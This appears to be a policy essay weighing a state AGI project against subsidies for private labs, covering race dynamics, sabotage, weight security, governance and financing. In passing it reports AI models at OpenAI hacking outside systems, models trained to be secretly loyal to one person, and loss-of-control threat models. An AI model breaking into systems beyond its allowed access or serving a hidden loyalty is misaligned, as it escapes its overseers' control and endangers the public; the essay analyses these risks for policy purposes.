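Politicians mention security of supply more than any other benefit. When US export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, customers abroad had no say. A country could keep basic services running through a similar interruption with its own model or with a foreign open-weight model that it had already downloaded. Many foreign open-weight models are better than Apertus. For this purpose, a country needs its own computers and people who can run them more than it needs its own training run. That favours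 the European approach, provided the sites keep enough capacity for public users.

Training a model at home makes more sense when foreign models have a specific fault, such as handling a small language badly or being trained on undisclosed data. Switzerland's Apertus addresses both problems for less than the price of a new school. At that cost, Switzerland could train a new model every year or two, which matters because such models quickly become outdated.

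The skills that teams developed in the Korean contest may last longer than the models they trained. *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* (남, 2026) reports that the three eliminated teams are applying what they built to defence, shipbuilding and robotics. Companies like Naver might have done some of this anyway, so it isn't all due to the contest. But the contest gave Motif a chance to show that it could get further with a small research team than several much larger companies did.

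These benefits depend on modest spending and a clear use for the resulting model. Korea's new programme is harder to justify on the same grounds, because $3.5 billion is far more than a country needs to train specialists or improve a model's Korean. It will have to produce something that Korean users choose over the American and Chinese models they can already get.

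## Whether one state project would reduce or increase the dangers

A Swiss or Korean project is too small to alarm another government. An American project that pooled the country's AI chips could change how China behaves, and it would put one organisation in charge of the most capable models. Supporters expect such a project to be more careful than competing companies, better guarded against spies and answerable to elected officials. Opponents expect it to provoke a race, attract more serious attacks and give a few people too much power.

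*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares one project with several. It tentatively concludes that merging the labs is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but calls the question "very unclear". Several of its arguments apply equally to private labs that take public money.

### Whether a longer lead allows more caution

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner worries about an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems quickly build better successors. Competing labs might rush through it because any lab that stopped would fall behind. A single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to improve safety, for example by delaying the next training run for three months.

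A single state project could reduce the dangers if pooling chips sped up the United States, China sped up by less, and the project used the extra time for safety.

Pooling would probably speed up the United States at first. By the earlier estimate, using every American chip instead of only OpenAI's would be equal to a little over a year of growth in training runs. Forethought lists things that could reduce the gain, including bureaucracy, fewer competing ideas and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The gain would also come only once, because after the project had all the chips, its runs could grow only as fast as the supply of new ones.

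China could respond by merging its own labs. If both countries made their largest training run seven times bigger, the ratio between the two would stay the same. The best counterargument is that export controls leave China with far fewer chips to pool and less chance of catching up by buying more. Forethought accepts that its forecast of a faster race could be wrong for this reason.

The most doubtful of the three premises is that the project would be willing to slow down. If politicians sell the project to voters as a way to beat China, they may find it hard to pause while China is still working. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. That may be slightly harsh after September's accord on controls and audits,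 but the accord doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

A lead also does not restrain the country that is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race. When one is well ahead, it may pause, but the other may then race because it sees a chance to overtake. Under those conditions, a bigger American lead would make the United States more careful but leave the risk from China in place.

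A subsidy would give the country a smaller lead than a single state project would, because the chips would stay divided among companies. It would also leave the labs competing with each other, so a lab that paused for three months could lose customers. But the government could regulate all the labs without merging them. Forethought points out that competition sometimes improves safety, since labs have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

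### Whether an open bid for superintelligence invites an attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argue that these assumptions imply a race would be too dangerous. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, perhaps by letting it disable a rival's nuclear weapons, China would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival. China might then attack the data centres before the project succeeded.

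The United States could avoid a Chinese attack if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little need to hurry. It could try to hide its progress, but a project this large would be easy to notice from its power use and supply chains. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave much time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

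Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a similar argument in their 2025 strategy paper. They expect a country that sees a rival close to dominating AI to sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter both sides from trying to dominate. But Rendall and colleagues report that the three also fear officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

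Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would start a war over a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. War would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was already improving itself, or if the two were already in a crisis over Taiwan.

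Sabotage short of war seems more likely. War on the Rocks (2025) cites a finding by Gladstone AI that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. A project on one site would be especially exposed. Spreading the run across many sites would reduce this risk but slow the training.

China would have much the same reason to attack a private lab as a state project if either were about to build something that could disable its nuclear weapons. But a state project adds a public statement of intent, which makes it harder for Chinese officials to assume that the Americans are only building products. A general tax credit for data centres would be less alarming, unless politicians justified it as a way to win the AI race.

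### A two-state example

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer that both hold back, but if one races, the other is better off racing too. The scores below are Katzke and Futerman's, arranged to fit that description. Higher scores are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
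| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States is sure that China will hold back, it should do the same and score 10 instead of 2. If it is sure that China will race, it should race and score 1 instead of 0. In practice it will be unsure. Call the chance that China holds back *p*. Holding back is then the better choice for the United States if

10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9.

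So the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that China will. The threshold is low because a country that races alone scores only 2 in the example. Katzke and Futerman think winning is worth little given the risks of war, loss of control and a coup at home. Someone who expected to control superintelligence would give racing alone a higher score. The next table shows how much this score affects the threshold.

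| Chance that the rival holds back | Expected score for holding back | For racing, if winning alone is worth 2 | For racing, if it is worth 9 | For racing, if it is worth 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 9.8 |

If winning alone is worth 9, each country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If it is worth 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust alone can't solve the problem, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 10.

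A state project could start a race by changing what the other country expects. Suppose winning alone is worth 9, and the United States and China each think there is an 80% chance that the other will hold back, so both hold back. Then the United States announces a large project, perhaps one meant mainly for safety research, and China lowers its estimate to 20%. China's expected value is now higher from racing (2.6) than from holding back (2). Once China starts, the United States has to race as well.

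Inspections could instead weaken a state's incentive to build superintelligence. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and considers that just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision.

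A state project might be easier to inspect than several subsidised labs. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from commercial AI, but the labs of 2026 use much of the same equipment both to train models and to serve customers. A government could open its own site to foreign inspectors and show that the machines were off. It would be much harder to prove that five companies had all stopped training while their data centres were still running.

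### Whether a state can protect the weights better

The RAND report on securing model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of security, from one that protects against amateurs to one that would have to stop the best-equipped governments. Those governments' spying organisations can have more than 1,000 staff, according to AI Frontiers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* places most labs at level two or three and says that level five could take five years of research and development. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

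Aschenbrenner's plan would rely on American intelligence agencies, which know the attackers and have experience vetting staff and guarding secret sites. A single project would also have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each.

A single state project would hold the only frontier model worth stealing, so spies would try harder and start sooner. Merging the labs also wouldn't remove the people and buildings that spies can target. Governments leak secrets too. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, took a large number of the agency's secrets, and it then began requiring two people to approve certain sensitive tasks.

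A state project's clearest advantage is that it could operate without customers. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet while ensuring that nobody can extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A government could keep its best model offline, while a company that did the same would lose the revenue that pays for much of its training. A state project that sold access to its model would have the same weakness as the labs.

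Strict security would also slow the work. Standard background checks can take months or even years, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap* expects protection against hostile states to slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". If clearing the core researchers took six months and they couldn't work in the meantime, the project would lose nearly half the time it gained by pooling chips. Letting them work during the checks would avoid that delay, but it would also let any spies among them work on the project. Nevo points out that only small groups need direct access to the weights, so this is less of a problem for most staff, but those groups would include some of the people who are hardest to replace.

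The government can also help companies directly, as The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* recommends. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several labs, or require them to protect themselves. That would cost more, since each lab would need its own guarded site and cleared staff, but it would avoid putting every important secret in one organisation. Public money could come with the same security requirements, as in IFP's proposal for special compute zones.

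### One careful developer or several that check each other

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a project that merged the labs could be safer, but takes no position on whether the government should merge them. The merged project's main advantage would be a single set of rules for when to stop, with no American competitor to undercut them.

In 2025 the labs tied new safety tests to growth in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. OpenAI promised new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic whenever it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind whenever it grew sixfold. A sixteenfold increase would trigger four rounds of tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy also let it lower its safeguards if a less careful company was overtaking it.

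Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of the project's technical staff be able to stop a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Staff might have to justify the pause to the project's own auditors within an hour, and if nobody resolved the problem, a board of technical experts would decide whether to continue. The president could also order a halt. Under these rules, an intruder or a mistaken employee could cause only short delays.

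The board would also have to approve each new stage, such as starting a run or using the finished model inside the project. The developers would need to make a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, and win a supermajority of the board's votes. But nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

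Merging the labs would remove the domestic competition that gives them a reason to cut corners, but foreign competition would remain, and in most proposals it is the reason for the project. A president who had asked Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China would probably not accept a long pause. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving the labs as they are.

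A single project would also lose some outside scrutiny. Its auditors and board would all depend on the same government, and there would be fewer independent experts who could recognise a dangerous shortcut. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that three labs each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is

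1 − 0.95³ = 14%.

One project would be safer than three labs as long as its own risk stayed below 14%. But if competition made the labs check each other so well that each one's risk fell to 1.5%, their combined risk would be 4.4%, slightly lower than that of a single project at 5%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and these calculations assume that the labs' risks are independent, which they aren't. Labs that copy each other's methods will make some of the same mistakes, so each extra lab adds less risk than the calculations suggest, but the labs will also be worse at spotting each other's errors.

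Merging the American labs would still leave developers in other countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of those could afford a frontier training run now, but everyone's safety may still depend on the least careful developer that can.

Most of the rules Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could also apply to subsidised labs. A grant agreement or a law could require a way for staff to stop a run, protection for whistleblowers and an outside board. A long pause would be harder for several private labs to copy, since each would need to trust that the others had stopped too.

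### Who would control the project

The strongest objection to a single project is that it would give too much power to too few people. Forethought expects it to have more resources than any separate lab and closer ties to the government. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society would have weaker AI than the people running the project. That would make a coup easier. The project's leaders might train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect this.

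Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse, because the head of a lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He thinks such power is safer with elected officials. He argues that American courts, laws and military traditions have lasted for centuries, while the labs' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He adds that the US military could already seize power, but that its generals are committed to refusing illegal orders.

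One of Aschenbrenner's own footnotes points to a serious weakness in this reply. He says a lab's chief executive wouldn't need the staff's cooperation for a coup, because AI would already be doing most of their jobs. A president with the same AI would have less need for generals to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. But the project's leaders would have some control over those principles, because the project would also train the AI.

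Aschenbrenner also compares one government with one company head. In 2026 there are several leading labs, and each faces competitors, customers, courts and regulators. His comparison would be fairer if one lab moved far ahead of the rest. Forethought suggests preventing this by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader would also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model.

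Fear of concentrated power also leads other writers to opposite conclusions. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI away from "oligarchs". Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security. Ackerman is right that private ownership can concentrate power, but nationalising several labs and merging them would concentrate it further. A government could own the labs and run them separately, but they would still answer to the same president.

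Allies could provide another check. Aschenbrenner cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States and Britain promised not to use nuclear weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. The precedent isn't very reassuring, because Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 and Britain gave up its veto less than two years later. An ally would have more protection if the project needed equipment or staff that the ally controlled.

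Subsidies leave power more spread out than a single state project would, but they can still concentrate it. If only two or three labs receive public money, they may outgrow the others, and a government that can withdraw the money has some influence over what they build. The public would then depend on a few companies that depended on the government. Open competition for grants would reduce this risk, as would conditions that Congress sets in law and officials can't change for one company.

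Forethought thinks how well the arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with many companies that would adapt and sell them. Or separate labs could keep developing models but need a central body's approval before training much more capable ones. Separate labs would probably be the more durable safeguard, because a government that wanted to remove them would have to fight their owners in Congress and the courts, while it might be able to change the rules of its own project with an order.

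## When governments would choose a state project, a subsidy or neither

Governments have rarely run a programme themselves when private investors were already funding the same thing on a large scale. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Who paid | Who owned the result | What private money was doing | Threat felt | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | US government | Government | Paying for some research, but no plants | A German bomb | State project |
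| Apollo | US government | Government | Nothing comparable | A Soviet lead in space | State project |
| US chip factories | Companies, with grants and a tax credit | Companies | Building mostly in Asia | Dependence on imports | Subsidy |
| Genesis Mission | Federal agencies, plus gifts from companies | Undecided for joint work | Paying for frontier AI, but little public science | Rivals in technology | State programme without a frontier run |
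| Chinese AI labs | Mostly investors, parent companies and customers | Companies, some with state shareholders | Growing fast, but short of chips | US export controls | Subsidy and shareholdings |
| Chinese chipmaking machine | Largely the state | Not public | Little, as no quick return was likely | US export controls | State project |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Public institutions, which released it to everyone | Paying for similar models abroad | Dependence on undisclosed data | Small state project |
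| Korean model contest | Government and companies | Companies | Too little to reach the frontier | Dependence on foreign models | Subsidy |
| EU gigafactories | About one-third public, two-thirds private | Consortia | Building mostly in the United States | Dependence on American computing | Advance purchase |
| US frontier training | Investors, customers and lenders | Labs | Spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year | China and unsafe models | Neither |

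The availability of private money explains the choice of a state project better than threat does, since every government in the table felt some kind of threat. No company was going to build a plutonium works or fly to the Moon at its own expense. Where companies were already investing, as in chips, governments mostly paid them to invest more or to invest at home. Apertus is an exception, but it was cheap, and its makers wanted a model with fully disclosed data, which Meta and Alibaba weren't offering.

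Ten very different cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a government will pay for frontier training if private funding disappears or if the government wants something that private investors won't fund.

### If private investors withdraw

If private finance ran short, governments would have more reason to offer loan guarantees or take over any lab that failed. By December 2026 investors had become choosier about which labs they funded, but they hadn't withdrawn.

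Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance new chips and data centres for Anthropic. Lenders provided much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue jumped. About $34.5 billion was for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips.

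Broadcom, a supplier that benefits when Google's chips sell, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The largest protected portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. On $24 billion, that difference is worth

0.0275 × $24 billion = $660 million a year.

Broadcom's promise is worth at most that much, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

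A government guarantee would serve the same purpose as Broadcom's, so taxpayers would take on a risk that a private company has already accepted. Google gave a similar guarantee for the rent at Lake Mariner, one of the data centre sites, and received the right to buy shares in the developer. A government could ask for the same right.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. There is good evidence for this, since investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. But a crash in AI would hurt Broadcom and Google at the same time as Anthropic stopped paying. A state guarantee would be worth most to lenders in such a crash, because the government's ability to pay doesn't depend on chip sales.

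The cloud companies are also relying more on outside money. Epoch AI's forecast that the five largest would spend more than their operations brought in from about the third quarter of 2026 rests on two trends. Their capital spending was growing about 70% a year, and their cash from operations about 23%. The dates for individual companies vary widely:

| Company | When its spending overtakes its cash |
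| --- | --- |
| Oracle | Already had by June 2026 |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 |

These dates come from extending past trends, and adjusting for the seasons delays the combined date by about three months. All five companies were still profitable, and their profits were growing. But Amazon's free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

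Investors have covered the difference so far. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies had raised $255 billion from shares and bonds by early June, more than twice the total for 2025. A government replacing that money would have spent nearly a year's worth of an Apollo-sized budget in just over five months.

OpenAI has had more trouble. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and its valuation. It expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, but a source put its reserves at $130 billion. At that rate the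 money would last almost three years, so OpenAI doesn't need a rescue soon.

Anthropic had no such difficulty. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company raised $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. By early December the shares were trading 45% higher, which valued Anthropic at roughly $2.2 trillion. Investors were moving to the lab they preferred, and a government has little reason to step in when one lab loses ground to another.

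A wider loss of confidence is still possible. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, lists a possible share bubble and AI companies' complex, opaque debt among the risks to the financial system, according to Radio Royal. If lenders can't tell who bears the losses, they may stop lending to sound borrowers as well as weak ones. The case for guarantees is strongest in that kind of panic, because they could save projects that would have repaid their loans. It is much weaker if lenders leave because AI isn't earning enough.

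### If a rival appears to pull ahead

A Chinese model that clearly beat every American one might affect Congress much as the first Soviet cosmonaut did in 1961.

If China were ahead, the right American response would depend on why. If China had more chips, pooling American chips in a state project could help. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, 2 December 2026) estimates that the United States will have six to seven times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. A Chinese lab that took the lead with less compute would probably have better methods, and more American spending on chips wouldn't directly close a gap in methods.

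The United States also has a cheaper way to protect its lead in compute. Goujon and Reynolds estimate that strict enforcement of controls on smuggling, remote access and chip exports would widen the lead in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. An Apollo-sized budget would add about 36% to what the four largest cloud companies spent in 2026. Even if it added 36% to the whole American stock of chips, a sixfold lead would grow only to about eightfold.

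Export controls have drawbacks too, including lost sales and possible Chinese retaliation. They also become less reliable over time, because the gap in 2030 could range from fivefold to seventeenfold under strict enforcement, depending on how many chips China can make. Under a looser policy, it would be threefold or fivefold. Goujon and Reynolds expect government policy to fall between the two.

Governments can also overestimate a rival's progress, as the United States did with Germany's during the Manhattan Project. Better intelligence about Chinese labs would cost far less than a state project and could keep a government from starting one it doesn't need.

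### If a theft or attack shows that the labs are insecure

A major theft would favour strict security rules first, and perhaps public money to help labs meet them. It would favour a state project only for models that no company could protect while still serving customers.

The United States had a partial test of this in September 2026. Basu describes the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far, and a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. President Trump responded with a voluntary agreement and in effect told the labs to regulate themselves.

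That is weak evidence about how he would respond to spies, because the trouble came from the labs' own models and no foreign government had taken anything. A theft by China would be a security failure that also helped a rival, so Congress would find it harder to leave the labs in charge. Even then, moving the most sensitive weights to a guarded government site would be a much smaller step than paying for all frontier training.

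### If models become decisive weapons

Governments don't let companies own nuclear weapons, and they might apply the same rule to a model that could disable another country's defences. If such a model had no civilian use, the state would be the only customer and would have to pay for it. A state project would then be the natural choice.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if developers built it soon. They rate four possible futures by level of risk, including the risk of "lock-in", in which a harmful state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

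| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

By these ratings, a government that replaced private labs with a national project would reduce misuse, for example by terrorists, but increase the risks of war and lock-in. It would not change the risk of losing control of AI. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and someone who thinks superintelligence is easier to control than they do would rate both options more favourably.

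Barnett and Scher prefer a halt, starting with building the legal and technical means to stop dangerous training everywhere. So a government that funds neither a project nor a subsidy could still intervene heavily. A halt would need inspectors and monitoring, which cost little compared with training, but it would also need China to agree.

### If training outgrows private budgets

Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Another two years of fourfold growth would raise that to about $640 billion, a little less than the four largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026.

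The leading labs have been able to grow this quickly partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once they run out of chips to take from others, fourfold growth in compute would require the whole industry's spending to more than double every year. Doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 gives

$2 trillion in 2028, $4 trillion in 2029 and $8 trillion in 2030.

The last figure is about a quarter of current US GDP and more than total federal spending today. A state could take over from private investors for a year or two at most. The first doubling alone would cost an extra $1 trillion, nearly four times an Apollo-sized annual budget.

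This condition favours a state project less than it seems. The government might pay for one very large run that no company could afford, if it had a specific use for the model. Otherwise it could accept slower growth. Epoch AI points out that level spending would still add chips every year, and that the chips would keep improving.

### If the state can get control without paying

Some researchers expect "soft nationalisation", in which governments gradually increase their control over private labs instead of buying them or building a rival. A government might start with contracts and reporting rules, then require security checks on staff and customers. Later it could demand approval for large training runs, station inspectors in labs as it does at nuclear plants, or appoint company directors. Full ownership would be a last resort, because it would be expensive and meet strong resistance in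 Congress and the courts.

Events in 2026 support much of this. Export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models, and OpenAI delayed a launch at the government's request. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order directs agencies to work with companies on securing their systems and protecting American technology from theft. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the order, which may mean it required little of them.

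The idea that rules tighten steadily fits the record less well, since President Trump cancelled the Biden-era reporting rule for large training runs. A president can introduce such an order without new funding, and the next president can easily remove it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the clearest current example of government control without funding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (through its parent, SpaceX) signed a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump described it as "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no fine. The document also mentions possible future laws. Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

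It had no dates until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

| By | What each company promised |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
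| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They respond directly to the failures of September.

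Taxpayers pay almost nothing for this arrangement, but the government gets little control. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments don't allow an auditor or an official to stop a training run. Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the chips the labs rent, aren't among the six companies.

A law could turn these promises into duties at little public cost. But even a strict law works better for preventing things, such as the release of a model, than for getting them done. The government can't easily make a lab spend $5 billion on a model with no commercial value, such as the deliberately misbehaving ones Hammond wanted to study, or keep its best model away from customers for years. The government would have to pay for either, through a contract or a project of its own.

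### Faster research and the new Congress

Rhodium Group notes that the leading labs have used AI for years to help with AI research, by writing code and making their chips run more efficiently.

If AI models speed up AI research a lot, the argument for government control will get stronger, but a new state project will be harder to start. If progress doubled in speed, a six-month wait for security clearances would set a project back as much as a year-long wait does now. A project that started from nothing would also lack the labs' unreleased models, which are now research tools. The government would probably have to hire or take over an existing lab, or use powers it already has.

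The choice depends heavily on what happens if AI begins to build its own successors without human help. Goujon and Reynolds say this isn't possible yet but may be close. If this gave the leader a lasting advantage, a president might decide that no private company should reach that point alone. If the effects came gradually, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued they would, governments would have more time for ordinary regulation.

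Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Goujon and Reynolds link the Democrats' victory partly to public anger at data centres and the influence of large technology companies, so a tax credit for data centres looks less likely than before. A state project also looks unlikely, because Democrats would have to give hundreds of billions of dollars to a programme under President Trump. Any AI law would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress may find it easiest to add audit or security requirements to spending bills that would be hard for him to veto.

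Some people on the left want to go much further. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for taking over the AI companies without rescuing their owners. But the Constitution requires compensation, and at its early December share price Anthropic alone would cost about $2.2 trillion, more than Congress approves in its ordinary annual spending bills. The government could afford nationalisation only after a crash, when it would also look most like a bailout.

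Forecasts of a US project are hard to score. Aschenbrenner expects one to be under way by 2028, but he describes several possible arrangements, including a loose joint venture, and doesn't say exactly what would count. Barnett and Scher expect growing state involvement but give no date or probability. If a project means that the government pays for, directs and controls the training, neither the accord nor a 5% stake in OpenAI would qualify.

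### A worked example

Suppose a government wants a lab to have a new one-gigawatt data centre for training. The site would be worth $50 billion to the public, on top of whatever the companies earn from it. The government can do nothing, guarantee a loan for the site at an expected cost of $1.9 billion, or build it as a state project for $38 billion. The state project would keep its model offline, so it would earn nothing but would avoid any loss from theft or misuse.

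Two conditions vary. Call the chance that private lenders refuse to fund the site *f*, and the expected public loss from theft or misuse under private control *D*. The value of each choice, in billions of dollars, is

nothing = (1 − *f*) × (50 − *D*)

guarantee = 50 − 1.9 − *D*

project = 50 − 38 = 12.

| Chance that lenders refuse | Expected loss under private control | Nothing | Guarantee | Project | Best choice |
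| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $5 billion | 44.1 | 43.1 | 12 | Nothing |
| 40% | $5 billion | 27.0 | 43.1 | 12 | Guarantee |
| 2% | $45 billion | 4.9 | 3.1 | 12 | Project |
| 40% | $45 billion | 3.0 | 3.1 | 12 | Project |

When lenders are willing and the danger is small, the guarantee mostly wastes money on a site that would be built anyway. When lenders are likely to refuse, it becomes the best choice but would also cost more, because lenders usually refuse for a reason. In the second row, the guarantee is better than doing nothing until its expected cost reaches $18 billion, which could happen if the chance of default were 60% and only a fifth of the loan were recovered.

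The state project is the best option when the danger is large, whether or not lenders are willing. This assumes that the project is perfectly secure and doesn't provoke a rival. If either assumption failed, we would have to subtract the expected damage from the 12.

Now add a security rule that costs $2 billion to follow and halves the danger. In the third row, the value of leaving the site in private hands rises to

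0.98 × (50 − 2 − 22.5) = 25,

about twice the value of the project. In the fourth row, a guarantee combined with the same rule is worth 23.6 and also beats the project. With willing lenders, the rule needs to remove only about a fifth of the danger to make the private site the better choice. Voluntary audits with no end date might not achieve even that. A strict security law probably could, unless most of the danger came from connecting the model to customers at all.
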